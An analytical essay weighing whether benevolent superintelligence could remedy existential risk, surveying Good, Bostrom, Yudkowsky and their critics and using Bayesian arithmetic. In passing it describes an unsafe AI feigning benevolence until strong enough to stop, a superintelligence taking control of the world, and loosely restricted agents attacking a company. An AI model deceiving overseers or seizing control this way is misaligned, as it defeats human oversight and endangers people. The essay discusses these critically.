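# Can the case for benevolent superintelligence as a remedy for existential risk be judged before superintelligence exists?

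## The claim that benevolent superintelligence would remove other existential risks

The remedy claim is that building a benevolent superintelligence, a machine intellect far beyond human ability with aims that are good for humanity, is a good way to reduce existential risk overall. Its defenders argue roughly that people solve problems by thinking, so a mind that thinks far better than people do and cares about them would solve problems such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war and dangerous new technologies. The idea is almost as old as serious writing about superintelligent machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the American writer on AI who did most to develop it, now opposes building superintelligence at all. Critics object that the remedy is imaginary, and defenders reply that every sudden new technology was imaginary until it arrived. The claim needs to be stated exactly before anyone can weigh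 these arguments.

### Terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), and an asteroid impact is the clearest example. Bostrom estimates that an object would probably have to be more than a kilometre across to end human life, and that one at least that large hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan would be horrific but would not qualify, since humanity could recover. An all-out war between the United States and Russia might. If a superintelligence kept every human alive in a comfortable world that had permanently lost the things that make human life worth living, that would also be an existential catastrophe under the second half of the definition, so it could not count as a remedy.

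A superintelligence is an intellect that far outperforms the best humans in virtually all domains of interest. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among those domains. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, was not a superintelligence because it could only play chess. The scientific community is not one either. It can do things no individual can, but it is too loosely connected to be a single intellect; nobody can hold a conversation with it, for example. A single program would qualify if it far outperformed the best virologists at designing vaccines, the best diplomats at negotiating treaties and the best specialists in nearly every other field.

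A superintelligence is benevolent if its aims are, and remain, good for humanity. Older texts call such a system "Friendly AI", and newer ones call it "aligned superintelligence". *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) calls for benevolent motivations that stay reliably stable while the AI improves itself. It gives the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people, because he does not now want to kill people. A superintelligence can lack benevolence without being malicious. Bostrom's stock example is one whose only goal is to manufacture paperclips, and which turns the Earth into paperclip factories.

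The last term is discontinuity. A discontinuous technology arrives as a large jump beyond the earlier trend, with few working precursors; the atomic bomb is the usual example. Many defenders of the remedy claim expect superintelligence to arrive this way. Bostrom thought the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years. Yudkowsky gave a mechanism in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Suppose that each improvement an AI makes to itself leads, on average, to *k* further improvements. If *k* is 0.9994, the chain ends after an average of 1/(1 − *k*), or about 1,700, improvements. If *k* is 1.0006, the chain grows without limit. A tiny difference in the AI's ability would thus separate a modest gain from an explosive one. The model assumes that *k* stays constant. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues conceded that it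 might not, because the easiest improvements come first and later ones get harder. They still judged a fast rise likely, partly because cheap spare hardware might already exist when the first capable software is written.

### The claim from Good to Bostrom

The idea that machines might take over all of humanity's problems dates back to at least the 1950s. Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of such ideas quotes the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected machines to surpass human powers and at some stage take control. It also quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who predicted in 1959 that people would hand over to machines "all the problems of science and technology" but left open whether a utopia would follow.

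Six years later, Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opened with a bolder claim, that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". This is the strongest form of the remedy claim because it makes building the machine early a condition of survival. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could then design even better ones.

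An article on the technology site Gizmodo points out that people who cite Good's paper almost always omit its opening sentence. They prefer a later passage, which Bostrom reprinted in *Superintelligence* (2014) and which appears in an extract on the reading site Bookmate. In it, Good calls the ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The first full statement of the remedy claim was therefore conditional, but only on docility, which is a kind of obedience. Later writers asked for good aims, which are harder to specify but would be more valuable if they could be achieved.

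By the late 1990s, defenders of the claim were particularly concerned about molecular nanotechnology, the hypothetical building of machines atom by atom. Pessimists feared it would produce tiny robots that would copy themselves and consume the living world. A satirical forum post, *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, reproduces a 1999 message in which Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30% chance of surviving. Yudkowsky expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, perhaps as early as 2003, and thought 2020 was the most realistic date for a self-improving AI. Given those dates, Yudkowsky was "not being picky" about which kind of superhuman intelligence came first.

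Two years later, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length design study for the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The study sets out what would make an AI help humans and not harm them, however intelligent it became. Its policy section also contains the first careful argument for the remedy claim. The argument starts with Friendly AIs of about human ability, which would take ordinary jobs. Those working as researchers would speed up defensive technologies ahead of offensive ones. For example, a Friendly AI working on nanotechnology would help build protection against rogue replicators but refuse to build weapons. The most powerful AI in the argument is what Yudkowsky called the Sysop, a superintelligence that would run the solar system much as an operating system runs a computer, and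 step in whenever someone tried to harm someone else. Yudkowsky wrote that a Sysop would eliminate the problems entirely.

Yudkowsky argued that success with safe AI would lower the risk from nanotechnology more than success with safe nanotechnology would lower the risk from AI, so humanity should face AI first. Bostrom reached the same conclusion in 2002 through what he called differential technological development, the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. He argued that a superintelligence could advise governments and shorten the period between the first destructive replicators and an adequate defence against them. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer, though it might help people reach superintelligence by copying human brains into computers, a route that some thought safer.

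In the 2003 paper Bostrom added the premise that if superintelligence is feasible, someone will probably build it sooner or later, so humanity will have to take that risk anyway. Humanity may avoid the risk from nanotechnology if superintelligence comes first, but will have to survive both if nanotechnology does. Bostrom concluded that to minimise overall risk, humanity should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

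The argument works only if building superintelligence is about equally dangerous whenever humanity does it. If another twenty years of research would make the machine much safer, building it early adds risk, and the order of the two technologies is not enough to decide when to build it. Bostrom recommended both care and speed without saying how much of one to give up for the other. In *Superintelligence*, eleven years later, Bostrom kept the argument about order but weighed it against the value of extra time to work out how to control such a machine, and devoted most of the book to how control could fail.

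Yudkowsky makes the largest promise in his 2008 chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". He argues that a Friendly AI with molecular nanotechnology could presumably solve any problem that can be solved by moving atoms or by thinking creatively. He warns readers against imagining this too timidly, as when they hope only for a cure for cancer. The underlying problem, he says, is that nobody can program biological cells, and solving it would get rid of disease in general. He believes success with Friendly AI should help with "nearly any other problem".

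In the same chapter, Yudkowsky describes a first-mover effect, in which the character of the first AI to pass some threshold decides the future of all intelligent life from Earth. This assumes that an unfriendly first AI could wipe out humanity, and that a friendly one could stop any hostile successor or keep humanity safe in some other way. Both assumptions rest on the same estimate of how powerful a superintelligence could be, so a reader who thinks no machine could be powerful enough to destroy humanity has some reason to doubt that one could rescue it from everything else.

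By 2010 the claim had been reduced to one sentence in an introductory paper that Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues wrote for the Singularity Institute. They were responding to a proposal by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun, to restrict dangerous technologies worldwide. They argued that an AI smarter than humans could help to "eradicate diseases, avert long-term nuclear risks", and enrich people's lives, and that such large benefits, together with AI's competitive advantages, would make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce. They did not explain how the AI would avert the nuclear risks, and they said they did not know when the rapid growth in machine intelligence would come.

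### The objection that AI may come too late

*Other Existential Risks* (2010) criticizes that uncertainty about dates. It was posted on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI that Yudkowsky had founded, and deals with the Singularity Institute's apparent belief that work on Friendly AI was the best use of its resources against existential catastrophe. The post's author thought such a belief needed a quantitative comparison between work on AI and work on other existential risks, and had seen none.

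One argument the author considers for putting AI first is that a Friendly AI, once built, would greatly reduce all the other existential risks. The post quotes a LessWrong user, timtyler, who wanted humanity to get out of its "current vulnerable position as soon as possible" and thought that intelligent machines would be a major part of doing so. The author accepts nearly all of this, agreeing that a Friendly AI would be very desirable and that, other things being equal, its usefulness against other dangers would be a reason to favour it. But the author objects that human-level AI might be so far off that humanity has to deal with the other risks now, without its help.

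This objection is about where to put money and effort, not about what a superintelligence could eventually do. Even a superintelligence able to remove other existential risks may be a poor investment if it would arrive too late to help with the most urgent ones. Yudkowsky had predicted superintelligence in one to ten decades, probably toward the lower end. The author accepts that the case for concentrating on AI would succeed if this forecast were right, but disputes the evidence for it.

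Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the Singularity Institute's paper, replied in the comments with three reasons for expecting AI within the century. The time left until 2100 was one and a half times as long as the whole history of AI up to then. Computing hardware was improving predictably, and cheap hardware makes experiments easier and attracts researchers and money. Brain imaging was also improving, and might show engineers how the brain works. These are reasons for taking an early arrival seriously, but they don't establish when AI will arrive. Another LessWrong user, Vladimir Nesov, argued that humanity must eventually get Friendly AI right or perish, so it might as well concentrate on that. The post's author respected this position but still thought the effort would be better used to avert nearer catastrophes that people already know how to prevent.

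In February 2014 the author added a note at the top of the post, explaining that the institute had changed substantially since 2010 and that the criticisms no longer applied to MIRI as it then stood. The note covers the organisation but not the more general point that a remedy can arrive too late. That point is now harder to support by arguing that AI is many decades away, because AI has advanced so fast since 2010 that few people would now rely on that claim. It still holds for a danger that could strike next year, since even a short wait for a remedy would be too long.

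### How positions have moved

Yudkowsky's views changed in stages. In a December 2004 mailing-list post, he mentioned in passing that he had once been mistaken about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences (Yudkowsky, 2004). That earlier belief explains much of his haste in 1999, because someone who expects every sufficiently intelligent mind to be kind has strong reason to hurry and no reason to be selective about which kind of mind to build.

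The 2008 chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic is more pessimistic about methods. In it, Yudkowsky calls neural networks opaque because their users cannot tell how they reach decisions, and he describes a nightmare in which the field has many powerful, mature techniques that cannot produce a Friendly AI. In a blog post from the same year, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he complained that the possibility of a rival finishing first felt entirely real to AI builders, while the possibility of accidentally killing six billion people felt much less real. His 2025 book with Nate Soares, listed in the encyclopedia entry *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

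Yudkowsky still accepts much of the original argument. He thinks that a superintelligence would be powerful enough to decide humanity's future, but he no longer expects that its makers could give it good aims. For those who trust his judgment, the change therefore counts against only that part of the remedy claim.

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches about the social effects of AI at Stanford, argues in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* that "AI will save humanity" sounds much more plausible than "AI will destroy humanity." He reasons that an AI that could design a deadly virus could also design vaccines, perhaps a universal one. In his view, AI could also help address asteroid strikes, runaway climate change and mass starvation after a collapse of supply chains or power grids, and benevolent AI could counter malevolent AI. He concludes that anyone who hampers AI may block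 the tools humanity needs.

The test shows that good uses are easy to list, but it gives little evidence of how probable they are or what would happen if one bad use came before all the good ones. Kaplan also uses "benevolent" differently from Bostrom and the younger Yudkowsky. Kaplan thinks AI systems want nothing and only carry out instructions, so good regulation is enough to make them benevolent, and doubts that "superintelligence" names anything definite. Kaplan is therefore defending advanced AI as a tool, whereas Bostrom and the younger Yudkowsky were defending an agent with its own plans that would continue to want the right things.

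### Five premises

Writers on both sides often accept or reject the remedy claim whole. It is more useful to take it apart, because a person can reasonably believe some of it and not the rest, as Yudkowsky now does. The claim needs all five of the following:

1. Feasibility: people can build a superintelligence.
2. Timing: it arrives before the other risks have done their damage.
3. Benevolence: its aims are good for humanity and stay good.
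4. Effectiveness: it can lower the other existential risks, and it does.
5. Net benefit: the reduction is larger than the existential risk of creating it.

Whether superintelligence is feasible is a question for physics, computer science and the record of AI research. A working superintelligence would settle it, but weaker evidence also counts, such as the existence of human brains, which show that matter can think, and machines' steady progress on many kinds of task. Bostrom made an even weaker case in 2003. He saw no good reason to assign a negligible probability to superintelligence within the lifetime of some people then alive, which justifies paying attention to the possibility but falls well short of a forecast.

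Judging timing requires two forecasts, one for superintelligence and one for the dangers it is supposed to remove. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids strike, but nobody has a comparable frequency for engineered pandemics or for a nuclear war that ends civilisation. The forecast for superintelligence is no firmer, as the 1999 dates show, and Yudkowsky himself pointed out in 2008 that there are no actuarial statistics for AI catastrophe.

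Yudkowsky and colleagues noted in 2010 that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was strong enough to stop pretending, so good behaviour is not enough evidence that an AI is benevolent. They wanted insight into the machine's motives. An engineer who inspects Deep Blue cannot promise that it will beat Garry Kasparov, but can confirm that it searches for winning positions. Yudkowsky and colleagues hoped for a similar guarantee about what a superintelligence is trying to do, including while it rewrites itself.

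Bostrom thought the second half of the premise, that good aims stay good, nearly followed from the first. An agent that wants X will not willingly become one that wants Y, because that would make X less likely. This is the Gandhi's pill argument again, and it is right about deliberate changes, but it covers only those. Bostrom also limited it to machines with a definite, explicit top goal, and admitted that humans may have no such goal. The argument is much less reassuring for an AI that is produced by training and whose makers cannot identify its top goal.

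A superintelligence's effectiveness has to be shown separately for each risk, with a mechanism, and the case is stronger for some risks than for others. Bostrom thought that a rocket with a nuclear warhead would have a good chance of diverting an asteroid if astronomers saw it in time, so a superintelligence would add little there beyond better detection. It might help much more against self-replicating nanotechnology, because the weapon looks much easier to build than the defence. Its effect on the risk of nuclear war is less clear. Bostrom's 2003 list of things a superintelligence might develop includes weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely. Such weapons might prevent a nuclear war, but the nuclear power might act before they were ready.

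A superintelligence that could lower a risk would not necessarily do so. Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that a Friendly AI would have to decide for itself whether to acquire such power over the world, and that it might be right never to do so, though he thought this unlikely. In that case, humanity would have a kind and brilliant adviser but would still face most of the existing dangers.

Showing that superintelligence would bring a net benefit requires comparing three risks. Background risk is the yearly existential risk without superintelligence, transition risk is the one-off existential risk of creating it, and residual risk is the yearly existential risk that remains once a benevolent superintelligence exists. Only a large fall from background to residual risk can justify a sizeable transition risk, so showing that superintelligence would be wonderful if it went well is not enough to show that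 building it is wise.

In the same 2001 study that recommended benevolent superintelligence as a remedy, Yudkowsky warned that people who find every existential risk equally intolerable may choose the more dangerous of two plans. They may prefer a plan with a 5% chance of escaping all existential risk and a 95% chance of running a 90% risk to one that is certain to run a 20% risk. The first plan would end in catastrophe about 86% of the time, compared with 20% for the second.

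## The objection that the technology is imaginary

All five premises are about a machine that nobody has built, and many critics think this is reason enough not to assess the case any further. People can compare a vaccine programme with an arms treaty or an asteroid survey because these exist and have records, whereas a benevolent superintelligence exists only in writing. Some critics conclude that there is no evidence for the remedy claim. Others think that believing it gives nobody anything useful to do, or that it draws attention away from people who are suffering now. A good reply to one of these complaints may not answer the others.

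### Fictional evidence

In 2010, the LessWrong user XiXiDu posted *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, a long question about the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. XiXiDu gave money to the institute and could follow much of its reasoning, but its estimates seemed to support one another without resting on any data. XiXiDu compared them to a "castle in the air" and asked whether the institute's supporters were "updating on fictional evidence", that is, changing their beliefs about the real world because of things they had only imagined.

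XiXiDu called superhuman AI a valid speculation but objected to how much weight people put on it. Someone who asks for large donations on the strength of a speculation should offer other kinds of evidence too, and XiXiDu thought the institute had offered far too little. XiXiDu also wondered why well-informed people such as the economist Robin Hanson and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky were not visibly alarmed. Hanson had debated the subject with Yudkowsky, so his calm means much more than that of experts who had never looked into it.

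One supporter answered with something close to the remedy claim, asking what else could solve all potential problems at the same time. This supporter had paid more than 3% of the institute's operating costs that year, yet expected it to fail and thought unfriendly AI far more likely than friendly AI. XiXiDu replied that it was more likely that a Klingon warbird could overpower the USS Enterprise. The point of the joke is that fans can argue carefully about which of two fictional starships would win without providing any evidence that either ship exists.

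Yudkowsky replied with an argument from expected value, which weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability. Yudkowsky argued that a person who finds the claims hard to judge should give them a lower probability, then support whatever does the most expected good per dollar, and wrote that suspending judgment is not a realistic policy. XiXiDu asked where the formulas and variables were. If someone claimed that a particle collider had a 75% chance of destroying the world, XiXiDu would want to know where the 75% came from.

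Yudkowsky is right that nobody can avoid the choice, since a donor who keeps the money has also made a decision. But the method starts from a probability, and when the stakes are enormous, that probability determines the answer. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* includes a more recent example, from a blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog, about existential risk in general. Suppose there is a 0.01% chance that the future could hold 10^52 happy people. That makes 10^48 expected people, so lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10^20 would save 10^28 lives in expectation. If the first guess is one in 10^30 instead of 0.01%, the same calculation gives 100 lives. It is hard to see what evidence could favor one guess over the other.

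Other replies to XiXiDu offered evidence. XiXiDu had doubted that anything could be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees. One commenter asked what would count as a reason to believe that something could, and the commenter's best example was chess. Chess players have Elo ratings, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts their results. A new grandmaster has a rating of about 2500, Kasparov peaked at 2851, and the program Rybka had 3265. Rybka was further above Kasparov than Kasparov was above a new grandmaster. On the standard Elo formula, Rybka's lead of 414 points gives it an expected score of about 92% against Kasparov at his best.

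Sceptics in the thread had two good answers. One pointed out that machines already beat people at arithmetic by orders of magnitude in the 1950s, and that doing well on easy problems is little evidence of ability on hard ones. Another thought that some problems might have a ceiling that any mind would soon hit. One model of this is a series of attempts at a record, where each attempt is an independent draw from the same distribution. The number of records grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts, from about 7 in a thousand attempts to about 14 in a million. The second commenter also mentioned compilers, the programs that translate code into a form a machine can run. A compiler can optimise itself, run faster and use the time saved to optimise itself again, but the gains soon run out. A third commenter objected that a compiler must produce code that does exactly what the original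 did, a limit that would not apply to an AI free to redesign itself.

The chess program Rybka played better than any human ever had, so even in 2010 it was wrong to say that nothing observable supported the idea of superhuman machines. But this evidence supports only part of the feasibility premise. We can't learn whether a superintelligence would be kind from a program that beats Kasparov, or from the much longer list of tasks at which machines had overtaken people by 2026.

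In another reply, a commenter told XiXiDu that nobody had observed a mind smarter than humans, and that such an observation was evidence "to which you would not be entitled". If such a mind already existed, nobody would be arguing about whether people could build one. The commenter still thought evidence was necessary, and wanted the case to rest on reasoning well grounded in known physics. XiXiDu asked whether the reasoning was in fact well grounded.

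### Beliefs that guide no work

Dale Carrico, who teaches rhetoric at Berkeley, thinks that people arguing about the evidence misunderstand what the believers are doing. *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains* (Carrico, 2013) describes a habit of inflating ordinary practical problems into promises of transcendence. Network security and user-friendly software become superintelligence and Friendly AI. Medical research and access to healthcare become immortality, and the administration of public welfare becomes a world of limitless abundance. Carrico matches these promises to the attributes of God, with superintelligence corresponding to omniscience. On this view, the promises hold a group of believers together, as a creed does, but don't help anyone with immediate practical problems such as closing a security hole.

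Carrico's best evidence is how believers respond to failed predictions. Champions of AI had repeatedly expected it soon and been wrong, but this did not seem to matter to them because they trusted Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip roughly doubles every two years. Carrico replies that if the underlying idea of intelligence is mistaken, adding transistors will no more produce a superintelligence than piling up abacuses would.

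A belief can hold a group together and still be true, so the religious comparison does not show that superintelligence is impossible. The charge that the goal guides no practical work is more serious, but it has become harder to defend. Whether or not they succeed, AI companies now hire people, buy computers and design experiments with superintelligence as the stated aim. The claim that superintelligence would be a remedy is more vulnerable to the objection, because people have done much less work on how it would remove any particular danger. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes taking a technology and estimating how long an advanced AI would need to develop it, or what resources it would use. Epoch AI thinks almost nobody is doing this. If someone estimated that an AI would need six years and a dozen large laboratories to produce a universal vaccine, and the estimate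 was badly wrong, a virologist could explain why, but a promise to solve every problem is too vague to check in this way.

### Scarce attention

In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) objected to a style of argument about future technology. A writer begins with an "if", something that might one day be possible, and continues with a "then", a consequence that demands action now. By the end of the sentence, the writer is treating the possibility as a certainty, and in Nordmann's words "an imagined future overwhelms the present". His main subject was using nanotechnology to enhance human beings, and his clearest example is immortality. If doctors could stop ageing, withholding the treatment might amount to murder, but it doesn't follow that anyone who doubts the research today is an accomplice to murder, because that drops the "if". A defender of the remedy claim makes the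 same mistake by moving from "a benevolent superintelligence could prevent pandemics" to "whoever delays it is to blame for the next pandemic".

Nordmann also shows how a trend can lead people to drop the "if". In 2002, paralysed patients with electrodes in their brains could spell out words on a computer at 2 bits a minute, and four years later they could do so at 40. According to the draft minutes of one workshop, they might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann objected that choosing letters through intense concentration is different from transmitting thoughts, so there was no single trend to extend. The same objection applies to extrapolating from chess ratings to general wisdom.

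Nordmann criticized Bostrom, among others, for writing in 2006 that assuming AI to be impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. Bostrom had added that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI made a big assumption that could well be false. Nordmann said this inferred equal probability from a lack of certainty, and compared it to creationists demanding equal treatment because biologists cannot offer absolute proof. The comparison is partly fair, because being unable to rule something out is no reason to think it as likely as not. But a forecast that there will be no human-level AI by 2050 also needs reasons. Bostrom's passage supports keeping both possibilities open, but doesn't show how likely either is.

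Nordmann concluded that ethical concern is a scarce resource, which people should not waste on incredible futures. In 2008 the philosopher Rebecca Roache replied that ethicists should attend to whatever is most valuable, whether or not it is speculative. An unlikely event can deserve attention if it would be bad enough, she argued. Ethicists who refused to consider speculative cases would leave scientific progress without guidance and would have to give up some of their most important projects. Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, answered that defenders of speculation forget that it takes attention away from other problems. While ethicists discussed machines that might one day read thoughts, for example, they mostly overlooked brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, which could already alter patients' moods and even their personalities.

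Both sides want attention to go where it does the most good, but they disagree about where that is. Whether a speculative scenario deserves attention depends on how probable it is, how much is at stake, and whether thinking about it early helps. Roache's own example shows why calling a fear speculative is not enough to dismiss it. She mentioned the lawsuit over the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared would destroy the Earth. In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2020) quotes her on the lawsuit and explains that scientists put the fear to rest by observing that particles from space with at least as much energy strike the planet all the time.

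Speculation can also be useful when the technology never arrives. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* argues that it can bring out values and questions that people would otherwise miss, and Nordmann himself accepts philosophers' use of far-fetched cases to understand human nature. But the remedy claim recommends building something, so this defence does not cover it. *Speculating about technology in ethics* takes a middle position that suits the remedy claim better: ethicists have to think ahead to keep policy from lagging behind, but there are limits to what anyone can know about the mechanism, benefits and risks of a technology that is still emerging.

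Nordmann distinguishes reasonable extrapolations from idle ones by asking whether the vision is used to justify research that someone is currently funding. Superintelligence would have done poorly on this test in 2007, but it now passes easily. Passing does not make the vision true, and Nordmann would still want people to ask whether the promises behind the research are credible. But thinking about superintelligence today also involves thinking about the present, which is what he wanted ethicists to do.

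James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, accepts that a great deal of money is involved and thinks that this is the problem. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a 2025 essay in the magazine Noema, he argues that talk of superintelligence is a strategy for power. Companies that warn of a godlike machine present themselves as the only ones responsible enough to build it, which helps them attract investment and escape regulation. Meanwhile, algorithms direct warehouse workers' every movement. "Such suffering is actual, while the superintelligence remains theoretical," he writes. He mainly criticizes the warnings, but his criticism applies equally to the promise of rescue, since a company can use either to justify its work.

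O'Sullivan's argument gives readers a good reason to discount what AI companies say about their own prospects, just as they would discount a drug company's opinion of its own drug, but it does not show that the companies are wrong. He names government bodies that concentrate on extreme future risks, such as the British Frontier AI Taskforce, but he does not measure how much attention workers would have received otherwise. His account also weakens the claim that superintelligence is imaginary. He says the prophecy is self-fulfilling because it draws money and researchers away from other kinds of AI. If he is right, the talk he deplores is making advanced AI more likely. He also concedes that the early theorists, though cut off from real AI systems, clarified questions about control and long-term risk that proved useful later.

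### From "if" to "when"

In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, published in late 2025, the computer scientist Cal Newport imagined someone at a bioethics conference giving an hour-long talk on the best fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience would interrupt to ask why the speaker was so sure that anyone could clone one, and would laugh if the answer was that genetics is moving fast. Newport thinks that writers on AI risk used to ask what would happen if superintelligence came, and after the release of ChatGPT began asking what would happen when it came, without ever having shown how anyone would build it. This is Nordmann's complaint, except that the change from "if" to "when" took twenty years.

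In a comment on the post, a safety researcher called Steven, who also doubts that today's language models lead to superintelligence, rewrote the story. In his version, tens of thousands of experts are spending billions of dollars on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, nearly all of them expect to succeed sooner or later, and some of the field's founders think the animal might wipe out humanity. In that case, he argued, somebody should certainly be giving talks about fences. He added that nobody demands proof before planning for a danger, and that people move a space heater away from the curtains without proof that it will start a fire.

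This is a good reply because it supplies facts that Newport's story leaves out. The number of people trying, their money and their expectations are all evidence, if imperfect. Steven also made the weaker point that "theoretical" technologies which once seemed like science fiction have often turned out to be real. Another reader doubted how much such general considerations show. The human brain is a physical object, which suggests that an artificial one is possible in principle, but mind reading should be possible in principle too, and engineers are nowhere near it.

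In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), Newport took a firmer view than before. "We have no idea how to create such machines", he wrote of superintelligence, and nobody even knows whether they are possible. By 2026, though, one of his 2025 premises, that the best coding models struggle to write anything beyond simple demonstrations, was no longer true. He also made a new argument, that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do along the way. He blamed this attitude for OpenAI experiments that summer in which loosely restricted agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. If he is right, pursuing superintelligence does harm even if it never arrives, and any estimate of the remedy's net benefit has to include that harm.

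One of Newport's readers went further and argued that superintelligence is impossible. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, and Alan Turing showed with the halting problem that computers have a similar limit. The reader concluded that a machine would always need human help somewhere. This assumes that a superintelligence never makes mistakes and can settle every question. On the usual definition, it only has to far outperform the best humans, who cannot settle every question either.

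In *Insidious Imaginaries*, the Serbian artist and scholar Dejan Grba (2025) makes the more modest claim that nobody knows whether a computer can emulate human intelligence, so the superintelligence in Bostrom's 2014 book remains an assumption. Grba also says that Bostrom never explains how superintelligence would come into existence. That is too harsh, since Bostrom describes several routes, as O'Sullivan acknowledges. But describing routes does not show that any of them would work, so Grba's first point still holds.

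### Is a discontinuous technology always imaginary beforehand?

Defenders of the remedy claim have a general reply to all these critics: a technology that arrives suddenly is bound to look imaginary until it does. No named author seems to have stated this as a complete argument, so the version here is a reconstruction. The 2010 commenter who told XiXiDu that some evidence was unavailable came close, and so did Steven. The nearest thing in print is a passage by the ethicists Patrick Lin and Fritz Allhoff, which Hansson quotes. They list things that people once believed to be impossible or impractical, from gas streetlights to personal computers, and suggest that it may be prudent to "treat most of these possibilities as reasonable until proven otherwise". In full, the argument might run as follows:

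1. A discontinuous technology has few or no working precursors.
2. Before it arrives, such a technology therefore exists only in people's descriptions and calculations, which is to say that it is imaginary.
3. So every discontinuous technology was imaginary until it arrived.
4. Superintelligence would be a discontinuous technology.
5. So the fact that superintelligence is imaginary is no reason to reject it.

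"Imaginary" may mean only that a thing does not exist yet. The second step is then true but has nothing to do with discontinuity, because next year's model of a car does not exist yet either. The word may also mean that nothing supports the idea except a story. The second step is then false, because a bridge that exists only on paper may have sound load calculations behind it. XiXiDu was asking whether superintelligence is imaginary in this second sense, so pointing out that it does not exist yet does not answer the question.

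Taken in the first sense, the argument does prove something, and Bayes' rule shows exactly what. The rule gives the probability of a hypothesis after some new fact comes in. Suppose, purely for illustration, that inventors propose 100 technologies and that people eventually realise 10 of them. Let R mean that a technology is one of the 10, and let I mean that it is imaginary when someone proposes it. Then

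P(R | I) = P(I | R) × P(R) / [P(I | R) × P(R) + P(I | not R) × P(not R)]

All 100 start out imaginary, so P(I | R) and P(I | not R) are both 1, and the answer is

(1 × 0.1) / (1 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9) = 0.1

Pointing out that the technology is imaginary leaves the chance at 10%, because being imaginary was equally true of the technologies that later succeeded and the ones that failed, so it can't help anyone tell them apart.

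So the reply is a good answer to a critic who dismisses superintelligence merely because it does not exist. It gives no support to someone who wants to build one, since the other 90 technologies were just as imaginary and were never built. This is easy to miss in Lin and Allhoff's list because every item on it is a success. Someone could make an equally long list of things that people once believed possible but that never appeared, such as perpetual-motion machines, which physics rules out.

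Hansson calls the reasoning that fills the gap a mere possibility argument. It holds that A can lead to B and B is desirable, so people should do A, or that B is undesirable, so they should avoid A. If A is superintelligence, the positive form yields the remedy claim and the negative form yields a ban. Such arguments are easy to construct, because almost any action could conceivably lead to something wonderful or terrible. Hansson does accept one when someone is about to put a pistol to his own head for fun, because it may be loaded. In most other cases, he looks for a plausible mechanism and asks whether there are equally good arguments on the other side. In 1969, for example, some people feared that polywater, a supposed form of water, would convert all the ordinary water on Earth and end all life. Its alleged properties made little chemical sense, and scientists soon showed that it did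 not exist.

### The cost of assuming a jump

If superintelligence would arrive discontinuously, as the fourth step of the argument claims, there may be no early signs of it to look for. Most proposed technologies produce crude prototypes and partial successes first. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 8 of the 10 successes had working precursors ten years before they arrived, and that 18 of the 90 failures also had some.

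| | Realised | Never realised | Chance of being realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working precursors | 8 | 18 | 31% |
| No working precursors | 2 | 72 | 3% |
| All proposals | 10 | 90 | 10% |

The absence of precursors is evidence, unlike the label "imaginary", and here it lowers the chance from 10% to about 3%. A defender might reply that superintelligence would come in a jump, so nobody should expect precursors. That reply doesn't change the estimate, because the 3% already allows for the two successes that came without any. To raise it, the defender has to claim that superintelligence in particular would certainly arrive without precursors if it arrived at all. That assumption alone raises the chance to 10 in 82, or about 12%, because the absence of precursors is then what we would expect if superintelligence were coming.

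Anyone who expects a sudden jump in AI progress needs a specific argument for it. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, reports that large discontinuities in technology appear to be uncommon. The group separates these from first appearances, which are ordinary, since anything that people measure from zero has to leave zero at some point. A large jump in a curve that is already rising seems to be quite rare, and AI has had rising curves for decades. One candidate argument is that humans have been vastly more successful than other hominids, though they are close relatives in evolutionary terms. Another is Yudkowsky's chain of self-improvements. These may be good arguments, and the case for a jump depends on arguments like them, because calling progress "discontinuous" gives no reason to expect it.

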